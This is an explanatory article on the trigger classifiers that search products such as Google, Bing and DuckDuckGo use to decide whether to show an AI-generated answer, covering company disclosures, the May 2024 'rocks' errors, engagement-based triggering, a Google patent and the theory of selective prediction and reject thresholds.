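# Trigger classifiers: how products decide whether to show an AI-generated answer

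## What a trigger classifier does and where it sits

A trigger classifier decides whether a query gets an AI-generated answer. It sits outside the language model that would write the answer, and in practice it often combines several classifiers with hand-written rules. It is easiest to see in search engines, which can always show a list of links instead.

A user who searches Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for "why is the sky blue" can get a written summary along with the links. Adding "-ai" to the search removes the summary. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's president of search and AI, disclosed this operator in June 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The language model is equally able to answer the question in both searches, but a rule outside the model removes the summary from the second. Here the user triggers the rule deliberately. In most searches, the company's systems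 decide whether to show a summary without the user asking, and a page of plain links usually carries no notice of that decision.

The best-documented case is Google's AI Overview, a generated summary that appears on some search results pages without the user asking for it. Users see the summary only if it passes the gate, which is the whole chain of checks between a query and a visible answer, including trigger classifiers.

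### The stages of a gate

A gate can have six stages: checking the user's eligibility, classifying the query, checking the retrieved pages, generating an answer, checking the finished answer, and displaying it. This is a general scheme, not any company's confirmed architecture. A product may merge, reorder or omit stages.

Eligibility rules can exclude an AI-generated answer before the product considers the wording of the query. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* lists the countries and languages in which the feature is available. France joined only on July 22, 2026, according to PPC Land's history of the feature, so an ordinary search from Paris a day earlier would have returned no overview on any subject. Eligibility can also depend on age. Under the rules Google gives school administrators, pupils under 18 with school accounts get AI Overviews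 only in some countries and cannot use Search Labs, the company's program for experimental features. Where a product has user settings, they also apply at this stage.

At the next stage, a classifier can sort queries by topic, form (a full question, a brand name, a web address) and risk. Google labels one high-risk group YMYL, or "Your Money or Your Life", which covers topics such as health and finance where errors can do serious harm. Classifying the query takes little compute because no model has written anything yet, but this also means the classifier can only estimate how good an answer would be from the words of the query and perhaps some context.

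Once the search engine has fetched some pages, the system can also test whether they contain an answer and whether they come from reliable publishers. Some queries fail these tests because little reliable material exists on the web. Such queries are called data voids, and Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives uncommon and nonsensical searches as typical cases.

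The model then writes the answer, but this stage is less separate from the previous one than the scheme suggests. Google describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the system runs several related searches at once across subtopics, and its models can find more supporting pages while a response is being generated. A check on the retrieved pages might therefore have to run more than once, or alongside the writing.

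A later check can examine the finished text, which no earlier stage could do. Google's patent filings describe one. In a passage quoted by the search-marketing firm Dejan, the system computes confidence measures for a summary and for portions of it. If the measures clear an upper threshold, the summary can appear at first with no other search results. If confidence is lower, the system can fall back on ordinary results. It can also color portions green, orange or red by confidence. Patsnap, a patent-analysis company, lists the components of a Google application on chat-style search in an order close to the scheme above: document selection, model selection, generation, the adding of links, and a "response confidence engine". Patents show designs that a company wanted to protect, and Google may run something quite different. Suppressed overviews are better evidence of a late check. These are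 summaries whose text is in the page code but hidden from the user.

The last stage is display, where a product can decide where to put the answer as well as whether to show it. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, explains in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews* that the search engine puts the generated answer at the top of the page only when the company thinks it is better than the other results. Otherwise, the answer appears in the middle, at the bottom or not at all.

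Checking before generation saves money and time, but the system has to predict how good the answer will be. Checking afterward lets the system compare the actual text with its sources, but by then the company has paid to generate the text and the user has waited for it. Someone who sees only links cannot tell from the page whether the system showed no answer because of the country, the wording of the query, the sources or the finished answer. Outsiders can measure the trigger rate, which is the share of a given set of queries that returns a visible generated answer. This rate depends on the queries in the set, so the rate for medical questions is a poor guide to the rate for shopping queries.

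### Refusals, filters, routers and web search

Four other mechanisms resemble a gate closely enough to cause confusion.

When a model declines to answer, which is called abstention, it receives the question and generates text saying that it will not help or does not know. If a trigger classifier instead blocks an answer early, the model may never receive the question, and the user has no explanation to read or dispute. Selective prediction, the theory of systems that may withhold an answer when they are likely to be wrong, applies to both cases because it does not depend on which component withholds the answer.

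Harm filters block particular kinds of text, such as hateful or explicit material, whereas a trigger classifier can withhold a harmless answer, for instance because links would serve the user better. Google's 2025 document has separate headings for "Safety Guardrails" and "Triggering". The two overlap, because the triggering rules are also meant to keep overviews away from dangerous topics, and a gate can include a harm filter as one of its checks.

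A router chooses which model will answer. Juan González Villa described a Google patent that includes a router, *Generative summaries for search results*, in November 2023 posts reproduced by the search news site Search Engine Roundtable. The system can use a classifier to predict the most suitable model for the query, look for certain terms in the query, or check the types of search results returned. In each case, a model writes an answer. The patent's abstract also covers using a language model "at least selectively", and the gate decides whether to use one. A single classifier could do both jobs if "no model" were one of its options.

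A trigger classifier can also be confused with a chatbot's decision to search the web. Many assistants answer some questions from what the model learned in training and look up others. Google's decision about AI Overviews is nearly the reverse, because Google always runs the search and decides whether to generate an answer, while a chatbot almost always generates an answer and decides whether to search.

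### Featured snippets and answer triggering

Before Google had AI-generated summaries, it faced a similar decision with featured snippets, which are passages it copies word for word from a single ranking page and displays prominently among the results. If a snippet is wrong, either the page is wrong or the passage does not fit the question. An AI Overview combines several pages into new text, so it can be wrong even when every source is right. Google has to allow for that extra kind of error when deciding whether to show one.

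Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, named the problem "answer triggering" and introduced it as a task. Earlier work on question answering had used datasets that excluded every question without a correct answer among the candidates. A system tested on such data only has to rank the candidates, not decide whether to answer. Yang and colleagues kept the questions that had no correct answer. They took 3,047 real questions from Bing's logs, paired each with the summary section of a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on, and had crowd workers mark which sentences, if any, answered the question. For 1,805 of the questions, or 59%, no sentence did.

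The task has two steps. The system must detect whether the candidate sentences include a correct answer and, if so, return one. In the method that the researchers tested, a model scores every candidate sentence and keeps only the highest-scoring one. If that score exceeds a threshold, the system returns the sentence, and otherwise it returns nothing. Yang and colleagues measured the results with three quantities:

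- Precision (P) is the share of returned answers that are correct.
- Recall (R) is the share of answerable questions that get a correct answer.
- F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

The study's main system reached a precision of 26.1%, a recall of 37.0% and an F1 of 30.6%. Adding one crude feature, question length, raised F1 to 32.2%, the best result in the study. The figures for that version work out to 329 answers returned for the 633 test questions, 92 of them correct. Its coverage, the share of queries a system chooses to answer, was thus 52%, and more than two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

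These scores are long out of date as a measure of what machines can do. *Hierarchical Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network for Answer Triggering* (2017) raised F1 on the same data to 42.6% with a model that considered the surrounding sentences as well as each candidate. The result for question length is still relevant because it suggests that the query alone carries some information about whether to answer, which early query classification depends on.

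Interest in answer triggering grew after SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, added unanswerable questions to its predecessor. *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* (2023) uses the simplest form of the task, in which a model receives a question and a supporting text and outputs 1 if the text allows an answer and 0 if it does not. A search company may withhold an answer even when the pages contain a good one, because the topic is sensitive or because it expects the summary to add little to the links. Google has publicly listed both among its criteria.

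Google's generated summaries began in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that users had to join. The company renamed them AI Overviews and launched them for users in the United States in May 2024. By May 2025 they had reached 200 countries and territories. After the 2024 launch, Google rather than the user decided whether summaries appeared. The experiment had a switch to turn them off, but PPC Land reports that Google removed it at the full launch.

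### Who decides: the system, the user or nobody

Google's system decides when to show an AI Overview. Google's help page classes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off. After a search, a user can select the "Web" filter to see only text links, but this doesn't affect whether Google shows an overview for the next query. PPC Land compared search engines' controls in June 2026 and found that other search engines give users more control.

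| Search engine | Control over generated answers, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | No setting; the Web filter or an addition to the web address gives links only |
| Bing | The "-ai" operator, or a browser extension that also makes Bing the default search engine |
| DuckDuckGo | Settings that include a complete off switch |
| Brave | An addition to the web address |
| Ecosia | A switch in the settings, in regions that have the feature |
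| Qwant | Off unless the user signs in to a free account |
| Perplexity | None; every response is AI-generated |

Google's lack of an off switch for AI in search has mattered most in schools. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in July that no setting lets children use Google Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) noted that parents and schools can turn off Google's standalone Gemini product. On November 3 Google said that it would switch off AI in its educational apps for school pupils unless administrators enable it. Schools that decline will also lose access to the search engine, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). Google described its policy as "more choice, not less". Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't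 Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, rejected that claim because the choices did not include a search engine without AI. The Los Angeles school district then disabled AI Overviews with a third-party filter, as Bonggolto (2026) reported on November 30 in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*.

In a second design, the user at least partly decides whether to get a generated answer. Users choose to open AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which answers far more queries than AI Overviews do. They may still get only web results. When Google introduced AI Mode in March 2025, it said that the system would generally show web results if it lacked high confidence in its response. Because the two products apply different thresholds, a query that returns no AI Overview may still get a generated answer in AI Mode.

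DuckDuckGo lets users choose how often answers appear: "often", "sometimes" (the default), "on-demand" or "never". With "on-demand" and "never", the user decides, since "on-demand" produces an answer only when the user presses a button. With "often" and "sometimes", the search engine decides for each query, as heise online's *Duck.ai and Assist* noted. Even on "often", DuckDuckGo told users to expect answers on just over 20% of searches. The setting appears to adjust how readily the trigger classifier shows an answer, without bypassing it.

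Chatbots follow a third design and nearly always answer. Someone who opens one has already asked for generated text, and there is often no page of links to show instead. Perplexity, a search product with the same design, has no traditional results mode. Without a trigger classifier to hold back weak answers, the model itself has to detect when it lacks the information to answer well.

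## What companies disclose about the decision

Most of the public evidence on how trigger classifiers work comes from Google, which has explained parts of its system to users, website owners, advertisers and journalists. Google has described its goals for the system, but has seldom disclosed how the software pursues them or how often it makes mistakes.

### Google's criteria for AI Overviews

Google's March 2025 document contains the fullest list of criteria:

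- An overview should add something to what people "might already get on Search today".
- Google should have high confidence in the quality of the response.
- Overviews should stay off queries about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics.
- Overviews "may not appear" where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical, as with current events and breaking stories.
- Google limits overviews on data voids and tries to keep misleading or satirical material out of the ones it shows.

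Google's criteria require an overview to pass two separate tests, added benefit and confidence. If someone searches for the height of a mountain, a generated summary would probably be right, but Google could withhold it because it would add little to a results page that already displays the figure. A good comparison of treatments for a rare disease could save an hour of reading, but Google could still withhold it if the system has low confidence in its accuracy.

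Most of the criteria are goals rather than guarantees. Google wrote that it had refined its systems "with the goal of preventing" overviews on dangerous topics and had made improvements "designed to limit" overviews on data voids. If an overview appeared on a dangerous topic, Google would have missed its goal but wouldn't have broken a promise.

Google's list of topics to avoid doesn't include health or finance. For "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) queries, Google sets a higher bar for the reliability of the supporting pages, and many of these overviews tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information. A question about drug doses could fall under this policy, or it could count as "highly sensitive", and then the user should see no overview. Google doesn't explain how it distinguishes the two categories.

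Google describes the triggering rule differently to site owners and advertisers. In May 2026, its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, stated that overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search" and so "often don't trigger". *About ads and AI Overviews* tells advertisers that overviews generally trigger on "no one right answer" queries, such as complex questions or ones where information from a range of pages would help.

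The advertisers' version doesn't quite match the others. Whether two medicines are safe to take together has a right answer, but a user might have to assemble it from several pages, so a summary could help. Google's word "generally" leaves room for such cases, and the page is probably a rough description for people buying ads. If it is accurate, though, overviews are harder to audit, because an outside reviewer often has no single correct answer to compare them with.

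The same page lists subjects for which Google doesn't place ads in overviews: adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare, politics "and more". The rule would be unnecessary if overviews never appeared on those subjects, and it means Google has some way of recognizing them.

### Separate rules for AI Mode

AI Mode normally shows a generated answer, but Google describes cases where it should fall back on links. One is low confidence, which Google expected in March 2025 to be more common for current events. Another is when the system determines that web pages or existing search features would answer the question better.

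For the most sensitive queries, AI Mode "leans on" systems that Google Search already had. These systems detect when a query might come from someone in a vulnerable situation, such as a person at risk of self-harm, or from someone looking for explicit content. Google aims to show links and existing features where appropriate.

Reusing the older systems has an advantage because Google has improved them over many years of real searches. But people use AI Mode differently from ordinary search. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), the May revision of the March document, reports that queries in early testing were twice as long as traditional ones. Users can also ask follow-up questions, so signs of distress may build up over several messages, even if no single message is alarming. Neither version of the document explains whether the older systems examine the whole conversation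 or only the latest message.

Both versions disclose that earlier questions can affect a page of links. If AI Mode carries over context and then shows only links, those links may differ from the results of a new search for the same words. In Google's example, a user asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?" A classifier that received only those four words could not determine that the question was about cats and dogs.

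Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to questions with slightly different wording, such as "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" The warning is about the content of the answers, but a trigger classifier that takes the query as input must also handle such differences.

Google handles some risks by shaping what the model writes instead of withholding the answer. It has designed AI Mode to avoid appearing to take a position on disputed topics. It also uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs, to favor statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved information supports.

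Google expects AI Mode to answer more questions as the company gains confidence in it, and says AI Overviews expanded the same way. Google therefore intends the thresholds to change, so a measured trigger rate will go out of date even if nothing malfunctions.

### The rocks answer and the changes of May 2024

Several of these criteria date from the first weeks after AI Overviews launched in the United States. In May 2024, people shared screenshots of absurd overviews, and Google published a blog post about what had gone wrong. Its main example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?"

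Hardly anyone had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discuss it. However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website. The search system found that page, which matched the question and was on a site related to rocks. An overview then appeared with a link to the page.

Google builds overviews to show only information that top web results support, and in this case a top result did support the answer. Checking the answer against its source would not have shown that the source was a joke. To avoid the mistake, the system would have had to recognize that the question was nonsense, that the page was satire, or that there was too little serious material to answer the question.

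Other overviews were wrong because they repeated sarcastic advice from discussion forums, such as using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In a few cases, the system misinterpreted the language on a page.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described a sample of them. Some affected whether an overview appeared. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries, added triggering restrictions where overviews "were not proving to be as helpful", and launched "additional triggering refinements" for health. Other changes limited the use of satire and humor as sources, along with user-generated content that could offer misleading advice. Google also said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

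The health change is the hardest to interpret. "Refinements" might mean that fewer health queries got overviews, or that the system became better at distinguishing questions about symptoms from questions about exercise. Google gave no examples or before-and-after figures.

The post gives one error rate, for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that had an overview. A violation was an overview that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against policy, so a wrong date for a battle wouldn't count. Because Google counted unique queries, a bad answer to a popular search counted the same as one that a single person saw. The rate also depends on how many overviews Google examined and how, neither of which it disclosed. On accuracy, Google said that overviews were "on par with" featured snippets in its tests, but it gave no figure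 for either.

Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But a new search shows only whether an overview appears at that moment. After Google changed its triggering rules, a missing overview could mean either that the screenshot was fake or that the fix had worked, and the public had no record of earlier results to check.

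Google had given a clearer number for an earlier fix of the same kind. In 2022, it made featured snippets trigger 40% less often on queries with a false premise, such as a question about what year a living actor died. That figure doesn't measure how many bad snippets remained, or how many sensible questions lost a useful snippet because the system mistook them for flawed ones.

### How engagement affects triggering

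The written criteria leave open how a system could know that an overview adds anything. Robby Stein, vice president of product at Google Search, gave part of the answer in a CNN interview with the reporter Clare Duffy, which the search trade press covered in January 2026. GoTranscript's *Google's Evolving Search with AI and Chatbots (Full Transcript)* records his description of a feedback loop:

1. Google tries overviews on a certain kind of question.
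2. It measures whether people click on them, engage with them or otherwise value them, using "lots of metrics".
3. If people ignore the overviews, the system stops showing them for that kind of question.
4. Over time, the system generalizes what it has learned.

Stein gave the example of a search for an athlete, such as a new starting quarterback. People searching for a player tend to want photos, a quick description, articles, and links to biographies and social media pages. If an overview appears and few people engage with it, the system learns to leave it out. Stein said overviews also tend not to appear for short questions or searches for a specific website, but a question about removing a two-day-old ketchup stain from a carpet without vinegar would probably get an AI response.

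Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement* concluded that Google bases the decision "largely" on engagement. Stein went further at one point, saying that the system will "only" show overviews if users have engaged with them and found them useful. Neither claim fits easily with the 2025 document, in which a dangerous topic or a data void can be reason enough to withhold an overview. Most plausibly, engagement helps determine whether an overview adds benefit, but other rules can block it regardless.

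Engagement is a poor guide to accuracy. Duffy said her dentist had searched for a comparison of two toothpastes and got an AI summary that discussed one brand but linked to the other. A patient could be misinformed by such a summary but still read it with interest and click on its links, which would produce good engagement figures. Stein said Google checks for errors separately, by running many types of questions through the system, checking the responses and reviewing the reports that users submit with a thumbs-down button.

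A lack of engagement can also be hard to interpret. Someone who gets a full answer from the first two lines may not click, but someone who scrolls straight past doesn't click either. Stein mentioned many metrics but did not explain how they distinguish these two cases. An overview with a caveat that the evidence is thin might also attract less engagement than a confident one, which could lead the system to withdraw the more honest answer.

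Once the system withdraws overviews from a type of question, it also stops collecting reactions to them, so engagement data would not show whether a newer model could write a useful summary for those searches. Designers of such systems often address this by occasionally trying the option that currently looks worse, a practice called exploration. Stein described an initial trial but did not mention later ones.

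The loop would have done little to prevent the rocks answer. Before the screenshots spread, Google had almost no searches for that question to learn from. Afterward, curious visitors may well have engaged with the overview more than people usually do. For a rare query, the result depends on which older queries the system treats as similar, and Google hasn't described how it decides that.

Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Overviews Show Less When Users Don't Engage* gave the engagement loop as one possible explanation for a sharp fall in overviews. In one analysis, they appeared on only 8% of queries by July 2024. But Google had added new triggering restrictions shortly before the drop, which could also explain it.

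Duffy also asked whether someone who regularly ignores overviews will see fewer of them. Stein replied, "Yeah, we are personalizing some of these experiences", but his example was that a person who always clicks on videos might see them higher on the page. He called personalization a "smaller adjustment" because Google wants to keep results as consistent as possible. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Personalizing Some AI Overviews & AI Mode Answers* (2026) interpreted this as very limited and perhaps only a test. Stein didn't confirm that ignoring overviews makes a user see fewer of them. If it does, an auditor with a new account may get different results from a long-time user who enters the same query.

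Stein said that people were adding "AI" to the end of their searches to make a generated answer appear, and that this was one of Google's reasons for building AI Mode.

### What Google's patent adds

Google's patent describes some mechanisms that its public statements leave out, though the company may not use them. Google applied for the patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, on March 20, 2023, two months before it opened its search experiment to the public, and received the patent that September, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

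The router in *Generative summaries for search results* can choose one model, several, or none. If its classifiers' outputs are close, the system can use several models and produce more than one response, or use none. It can also use none when the ordinary search results are already of high quality.

That last option closely resembles the added-benefit test that Google published two years later. Combined with the rule on data voids, it would make overviews least likely when the source pages are so good that the system has little to add, or so poor that they contain little usable material.

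The patent and the later policy treat weak sources differently. If the pages for a query are low quality or too similar, the system in the patent can add pages from related queries and summarize the larger set. Google's 2025 criteria favor showing fewer overviews in such cases. A product could do both by searching further first, then withholding the overview if it still finds nothing reliable.

The patent also describes running several language models in parallel and displaying only one of their summaries. The system might choose the summary that most resembles the others, or one that includes or lacks certain terms. Comparing the summaries could catch errors that appear in only one of them. It wouldn't help much with the rocks question, because several models reading the same satirical page could all repeat its claim.

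Location can also affect which sources are retrieved. In the patent's example, a search for "history of Louisville" could return different pages in Louisville, Kentucky, and Louisville, Colorado, and so produce different summaries. If the decision to show an overview also depends on the quality of the retrieved pages, users in one city might get an overview while users in the other get only links.

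The patent's 22 claims, which define what it legally protects, cover revising a summary after the user has interacted with a search result and marking parts of a summary according to the system's confidence in them. The option of using no model appears only in the longer description, which repeatedly states that components "can be omitted". The description therefore shows that Google's engineers had considered withholding summaries by early 2023, but it reveals little about how Google Search does so now.

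### How the statements have changed since 2025

Google has become less explicit about its position on news. When it revised its document in May 2025, it removed the caution about breaking stories and the remark that AI Mode would fall back on links more often for current events. It kept the other criteria.

| Date | Google's published position on news |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news topics |
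| March 2025 | AI Overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories; AI Mode is more likely to show only links for current events |
| May 2025 | Neither caution appears in the revised document |

Google may have removed the sentence because it relaxed the rule, or it may have kept the rule and stopped mentioning it. Only measurements of actual searches can show whether news queries still get fewer overviews.

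Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, released in November 2026, covers the related subject of how the company selects links and checks that responses are accurate. According to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, the system first checks that the ranked search results are relevant to the query, then gives the model snippets from those pages as the basis for the summary. The document also covers checks made before a response appears. It thus supports two parts of the general scheme that earlier evidence only suggested, a check on the retrieved pages and another before display. However, a relevant page can still be unreliable, as the satirical page about eating rocks was.

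By December 4, 2026, Google's guide for site owners also no longer included the statement that overviews "often don't trigger." The newer guide contains advice on writing and organizing web pages but nothing about when overviews appear. This may just be tidying, since Schwartz (2026) reported on December 2, in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*, that the company was cleaning up older content. The March 2025 document and its May revision remain the most detailed public account of which queries qualify for an overview.

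The new guide contains a rule that could affect triggering indirectly. A site can appear in a generated answer only if it is included in Google's generative AI features through Search Console, the company's tool for site owners. If many reliable publishers on a subject opted out, Google would have fewer good pages to summarize, and the subject could become a data void for the model even though the ordinary search links still worked. Google hasn't explained whether it considers this when deciding whether to show an answer.

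Google gives families less information than it gives site owners. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* assessment, based on tests from May 19 to July 1, 2026, found that neither Google's family safety guidance nor its collection of search content policies mentions AI Overviews or AI Mode, so a parent who reads those pages would not learn that Google has triggering rules.

### What remains unpublished

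Google has never given a number for "high confidence", so outsiders can't tell whether a wrong overview was a malfunction or an error the threshold allows. If a system shows every answer with an estimated chance of at least 90% of being right, about one in ten of the weakest answers it shows will be wrong, even if its estimates are perfect. Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce that to about one in a hundred, but users would see fewer overviews.

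Google has not published a list of the topics it considers too sensitive for an overview. The closest equivalent is its list for ads, which is incomplete and serves a different purpose. A detailed list could help people phrase dangerous questions to get past the classifier, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact rules private. That argument is weaker for broad categories, since Google has already named several for advertisers.

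A trigger classifier can show an overview that it should have withheld, or withhold one that would have helped, and published error rates cover only a small part of these mistakes. Google's figure of one in 7 million covers a narrow class of the first error, and the company has released nothing comparable about the second. It is also unclear how often overviews appear. DuckDuckGo has given its users a rough figure, but Google wrote in its guide only that its overviews "often don't trigger".

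Google is more open about changes to its ranking of web pages than about changes to triggering. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a site, launched by Google in November 2026, that brings together information about its ranking systems, notice periods, status updates and ways to give feedback. *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new documentation also explains when sites get advance notice of major ranking updates and how to use an appeal route in the United Kingdom. Google has published no similar record of changes to triggering.

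Outsiders therefore often have to discover changes to AI Overviews for themselves. In August 2026, some overviews on desktop began to appear fully expanded, without the user clicking "Show more". Schoon (2026), in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, described the change as widely applied. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that Google had not officially announced it and that the co-founder of a search-marketing agency had pointed it out on X. The change also removed a click that could have shown interest in an overview. If Google had been using that click to decide which searches should get overviews, its engagement data from before and after August would not be directly comparable.

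## The theory of when to withhold an answer

Google keeps its confidence threshold private, but researchers have studied for decades how to set one. They call the subject selective prediction, selective classification or classification with a reject option. It began with systems that sort inputs into categories and can withhold a label when confidence is low. A search engine can withhold an AI-generated answer in a similar way, but the user still gets a page of links.

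*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) cites two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, as among the earliest studies of when to withhold an answer. In a simple version of Chow's model, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a fixed penalty c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c.

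*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, where the system should answer only if p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A trigger classifier's estimate of answer quality can therefore be imprecise, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also showed that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated from how often it rejects. This would be useful to a search company, which can count withheld answers far more easily than wrong ones. But the calculation depends on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different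 categories.

### Risk and coverage

A system that answers fewer questions can usually get a larger share of them right. El-Yaniv and Wiener measured this trade-off with coverage and risk, where risk is the average loss on the answered inputs. If every mistake counts the same, risk is the error rate among the answers shown.

With noise-free data, a learner can avoid ever being wrong by answering only when every candidate rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the learner will answer nearly everything once it has enough data. If the number is infinite, in some cases it must reject every input. Real searches are much messier, so a company that promised never to show a wrong overview might be unable to show any.

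*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a way to manage the trade-off between coverage and errors by choosing an error limit. The method takes a trained image classifier, ranks a set of labeled examples by the classifier's confidence, and finds the lowest confidence cutoff that meets the limit. Because the error rate observed in a sample can be low by chance, the method compares the limit with a cautious upper estimate instead. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to label everything. It could still label 96% of the images with an error limit of 5%, 85% with a limit of 2%, and 79% with a limit of 1%.

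*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies much the same procedure to language models that answer questions. The procedure works with any uncertainty score, but a poor score leaves few answers above the cutoff. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the score came from asking a model to verify its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 46.3% at a 10% error rate, compared with 0.9% when the score was the average likelihood of the answer's words. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking helped less, and a different likelihood score did better.

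A system that answers only the ten easiest questions in a test of a hundred may have perfect accuracy on those ten, so comparing systems by accuracy alone can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares error rates at matched coverage, where each system answers the same share of questions. Likewise, a search product may have a lower error rate among visible overviews because its answers are better or only because it shows fewer of them.

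A company can use this theory without putting a number on how bad a mistake is. It can set a maximum error rate and answer as often as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's: estimate the expected loss for each input and answer if it is below a threshold. Any threshold therefore implies some view of how bad a mistake is, even if the company never stated one.

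### The display rule

For a search engine, the rule needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that the generated answer is right, B the benefit to the user if it is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and V the value of showing links alone. Showing the answer is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. The system should show it when that exceeds V:

pB − (1 − p)H > V

p(B + H) > V + H

p > (V + H) / (B + H)

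*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for deciding when to trust a model's output, and the same result follows from it. The formula assigns a separate value to each of four cases: trusting a right output, trusting a wrong one, not trusting a right one, and not trusting a wrong one. The display rule is the case where withholding an answer is worth V whether the answer is right or wrong.

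Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a page of links is worth 0.2. The threshold then depends on the harm a wrong answer would do.

| Harm if wrong (H) | Show the answer if p is above | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4 in 5 |
| 4 | 0.84 | About 1 in 6 |
| 50 | About 0.984 | About 1 in 64 |

An H of 4 might suit a question about removing a stain, and an H of 50 a question about a drug dose. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a single threshold for all topics is wrong. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of being right. Showing the stain answer is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which beats the 0.2 from links, but showing the dose answer is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. If the company applied the stain threshold of 0.84 to every topic, it would show the dangerous dose answer. If it applied the dose threshold of 0.984, it would withhold the useful stain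 answer.

Chow's model can handle such differences. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for declining depend on the input, so each query can have its own threshold. When a query's topic is uncertain, the rule can use the average harm. A query with a 10% chance of H = 50 and a 90% chance of H = 4 has an average H of 8.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.92.

Error limits, like thresholds, need to be set separately for each group of inputs. A company that caps its overall error rate at 5% could meet the cap with a 1% error rate on 90% of its answers and a 41% error rate on the other 10%, which might all be medical. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids this problem by controlling the risk for each group.

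The threshold also depends on V, the value of the links. If the results page already displays a mountain's height, V might be 0.9, and with an H of 4 the threshold rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Google's added-benefit criterion has the same effect. In a data void the links are worth little, so the threshold falls slightly, to 0.80 if V is zero. But poor pages also make the answer less likely to be right, and p will usually fall much more than the threshold does.

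### Rare dangers and false alarms

Applying the rule requires identifying dangerous queries, which is hard mainly because they are rare. Suppose a search engine receives one million queries, of which 0.1% are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
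| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses 50 dangerous queries and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all queries correctly, but under 9% of the queries it blocks are dangerous.

Most people expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the dangerous queries are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intruders. If a detector catches all of those records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

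Catching more of the dangerous queries would barely raise the proportion of blocks that are correct. If the search classifier caught all 1,000, the proportion would be about 9.1%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 16%. To make half of the blocks correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

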